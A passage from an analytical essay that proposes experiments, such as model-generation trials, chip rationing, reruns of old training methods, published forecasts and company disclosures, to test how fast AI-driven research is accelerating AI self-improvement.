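Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial of this kind to measure the benefit of extra capability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so Anthropic could measure how much more productive its research becomes when it switches from 4.7 to 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% gain and estimate the recent return at 9%. A result clearly above 15%, repeated with later models, would favour the fast hypothesis,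 and one that stayed well below 15% would favour the slow one. Because the threshold depends on the returns to research (r), the trial can't distinguish the two hypotheses without a better estimate of r.

To distinguish 9% from 15%, the company would need about 4,200 tasks if they varied as much as the 246 in METR's 2025 trial of software developers. If each task took two hours, 210 people could do them all in a 40-hour week. If the company instead compared models five points apart, the two rates would compound to gains of 54% and 101%, and about 170 tasks would be enough. But the result would be an average over five points, so it could hide a return that was rising or falling.

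Research can also speed up by less than the tasks that make it up. If the pace of research is proportional to the square root of labour, as Cotra assumes, a 15% faster pace requires people to work 32% faster. A company that measured only task times and found a 15% improvement might wrongly conclude that it had reached the threshold.

People's behaviour could bias the results in either direction. Teams with the new model would share code and ideas with the others, which would make the model look less useful. Teams without it might put off suitable projects until they got access, which would make it look more useful. In METR's second trial, many developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. Such avoidance should be less severe here, because teams would only have to use a slightly older model for a few weeks.

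### Rationing chips

If AI supplies far more labour while the number of chips stays fixed, researchers may not be able to run enough experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving randomly chosen compute budgets to research teams with the same number of people and the same AI tools, then comparing how much they innovate.

The size of the budget cut matters a great deal. The table uses the earlier formula for research output, with equal weights on labour and compute and two values for the elasticity of substitution.

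| Chips per team | Research output, elasticity 1 | Research output, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 100% | 100% |
| Half | 71% | 67% |
| A tenth | 32% | 18% |

If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.3, an experiment that halves budgets would need about 415 teams per group to tell the two elasticities apart, while one that cuts budgets to a tenth would need only about 5. Teams of people probably vary more than that. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the experiment that cuts budgets to a tenth would need about 42 teams per group.

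A single cut in chips can't determine the elasticity, because the true weights are unknown. With a tenth of the usual chips, output would fall to 18% of its usual level if the elasticity were 0.5 and the weights were equal, but also if the elasticity were 1 and compute had a weight of 0.74. Adding a group with a hundredth of the usual chips would help distinguish these cases, because its output would fall to 2.0% in the first and 3.3% in the second.

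If research progress held up well when chips were scarce, that would favour the fast hypothesis, because it would suggest that a company could make up for a fixed supply of chips with more AI labour. A collapse in progress would favour the slow hypothesis. But a short trial might understate the importance of chips, because teams with few chips could get by for a while on ideas that better-equipped teams had tested. Teams short of chips might also turn to methods that work only in small runs, and these would seem successful until someone tried them at full size.

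Cunningham and colleagues consider randomising both labour and compute ideal but expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers, which would be cheaper and would let a company vary labour 100-fold or more. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers are unlikely to reveal the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Doubling the researchers would raise output by 41% if the elasticity is 1 and by 33% if it is 0.5, a difference too small for managers to judge reliably.

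### Rerunning old methods on old and new data

In controlled experiments, researchers can also train models with methods from several years, using a range of compute budgets, and measure how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. If newer methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, a company with a fixed supply of chips could keep benefiting from research, as the fast hypothesis requires. If the savings appear mainly in large runs, such a company could achieve less than the past record suggests.

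Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise these results as efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold a year for the largest, counting only pre-training. Dividing by the growth in OpenAI's research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did, gives an r of about 0.35 for small runs and 0.80 for large ones. If a company with fixed chips could make only small-scale progress, its self-improvement loop would be less than half as strong as the large-scale figure implies.

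A larger version of the experiment is affordable. Training one method at four sizes, from 45 chip-hours up to 45,000 in tenfold steps, would take about 50,000 chip-hours, or $250,000 at $5 an hour. Testing ten methods would cost $2.5 million. The main danger is that recent methods would be tuned better, because people know much more about how to get good results from them. AI agents could spend equal effort tuning each method. But no rerun can show which methods researchers would have found if they had never expected to get more chips.

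The same approach can separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Researchers would train four models, one for each pairing of the old or new algorithm with the old or new data. Suppose their efficiency, relative to the model with the old algorithm and old data, is as follows:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 1 | 10 |
| New algorithm | 3 | 40 |

Here the new data raise efficiency 10-fold with the old algorithm and about 13-fold with the new one, so there is no single correct way to divide the improvement between the data and the algorithm, although the data contribute more in either case.

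Ho and Whitfill write that such a result could lower their confidence in a rapid software-driven explosion. How much it should lower it depends on whether AI agents can make good data without human experts. Researchers could test this by adding a third dataset that agents produced on their own. If models trained on it did as well as those trained on the new data, the need for good data wouldn't be much of an obstacle to fast self-improvement. As with distillation, though, researchers would have to count the compute behind any larger model that wrote the dataset.

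Future tests of AI researchers could also score data research and algorithm design separately. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) cites RSIBench-Data, a benchmark for data research, and AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark for algorithm design. An agent could be good at one and poor at the other, and a combined score would hide the difference.

### Putting forecasts on record

The cheapest experiment doesn't change how a company works. Before the company scores an unreleased model, people who favour each hypothesis publish how much they expect it to improve on the last one, given its training compute and the company's staff and chips. An outside group then reveals the score. Everyone has to agree beforehand on the index, the formula and which models count, because METR's estimate for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on those choices.

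One score is only weak evidence of whether self-improvement is fast or slow. Suppose the fast forecast is a gain of 12 points, the slow forecast is 8, and each has a standard error of 3. If the model gains exactly 12, that result is about 2.4 times as likely under the fast forecast. Someone who initially gave the fast forecast a 50% chance of being right should raise that to about 71%. Three such results, with independent errors, would raise it to about 94%. The forecasts also depend on assumptions about things other than feedback, so a forecaster could be right about the feedback and still predict the score less accurately because the company had an unusually good idea.

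METR and the Forecasting Research Institute have tried a longer-range version. For METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), they defined a threefold acceleration precisely enough to forecast. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. These forecasts help us judge whether later events are surprising, but they don't separate the hypotheses, because growth in effective compute could triple through spending alone.

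Greenblatt forecast a small speed-up this year, which thezvi contrasts with METR's clearly higher estimate. A critic can still attribute the difference to the index or the baseline, so both sides need to agree on these in advance to make that objection harder.

### Who has the data?

Universities and nonprofits could rerun old methods and test publicly available models on small research problems. Only AI companies can ration chips among their own teams, hold back a new model, or test methods at full scale. They also have the unreleased models and the records of how they built them. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that Anthropic shared much more with METR than METR had expected, so companies can open their records to outsiders, but that doesn't mean they would publish them.

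Writing for the research organisation RAND in October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list what companies could feasibly publish. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, several of which companies could easily start tracking.

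| Information | Proposed or found missing by | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | A better estimate of growth in efficiency |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | Cunningham and colleagues | Growth in research effort, and so a better estimate of r |
| Compute for experiments that AI directs | Sarma and colleagues | How much of the research AI controls |
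| Share of technical advances that came from AI | Cunningham and colleagues; Sarma and colleagues | A check on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration |
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI has sped up work other than coding |

Spending figures would be the most useful, because they would replace guesses in every estimate of r. The share of advances that came from AI is harder to define, though it sounds more relevant. If a researcher suggests a direction, an agent tries 50 versions and the researcher picks one, people could reasonably disagree about who made the advance. Companies would need a common rule for assigning credit before anyone could compare their figures.

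Secrecy is easier to handle for some of these measures than for others. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. Governments could then publish industry totals. These would improve estimates of how fast research inputs are growing but hide differences between companies, such as when one company hires quickly while its chip supply stays flat. Those differences are the best chance of separating the effects of labour and compute without an experiment. Outside researchers with confidential access to each company's figures could analyse the differences and publish only the resulting estimates.

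### What an experiment can settle

Experiments can settle much of the dispute about the current self-improvement loop. They can show whether newer models get more research out of the same chips after the easier improvements are gone, how much a shortage of chips slows research, and whether past methods needed large training runs to show their benefits. A company could start comparing model generations now, using models it already has, instead of waiting years for its capability index to show a clear curve. If four generations showed shrinking gains, and the larger runs showed the same pattern, it would be hard to maintain that AI's own research was already accelerating self-improvement.

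A positive result would be less decisive, because better research speeds up self-improvement only if it reaches the next model. Burtsev calls the fraction of the potential gain that survives testing, integration and training "operational closure". If AI's help would produce a feedback gain of 1.5 under ideal conditions, but only 60% of it reached the next model, the actual gain would be 0.9, and each round of improvement would be smaller than the last. Measuring that fraction requires tracking ideas through testing, integration and training at a real company.

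No experiment on today's models can settle how long a strong self-improvement loop would last. That depends on how far software can improve, whether resources that are plentiful for current models become scarce for future ones, and whether AI finds new methods once the present ones are exhausted. Researchers can repeat the tests on each new model to see when the gains start to shrink, but if the fast hypothesis is true, they will have less and less time to test each model before the next one arrives.
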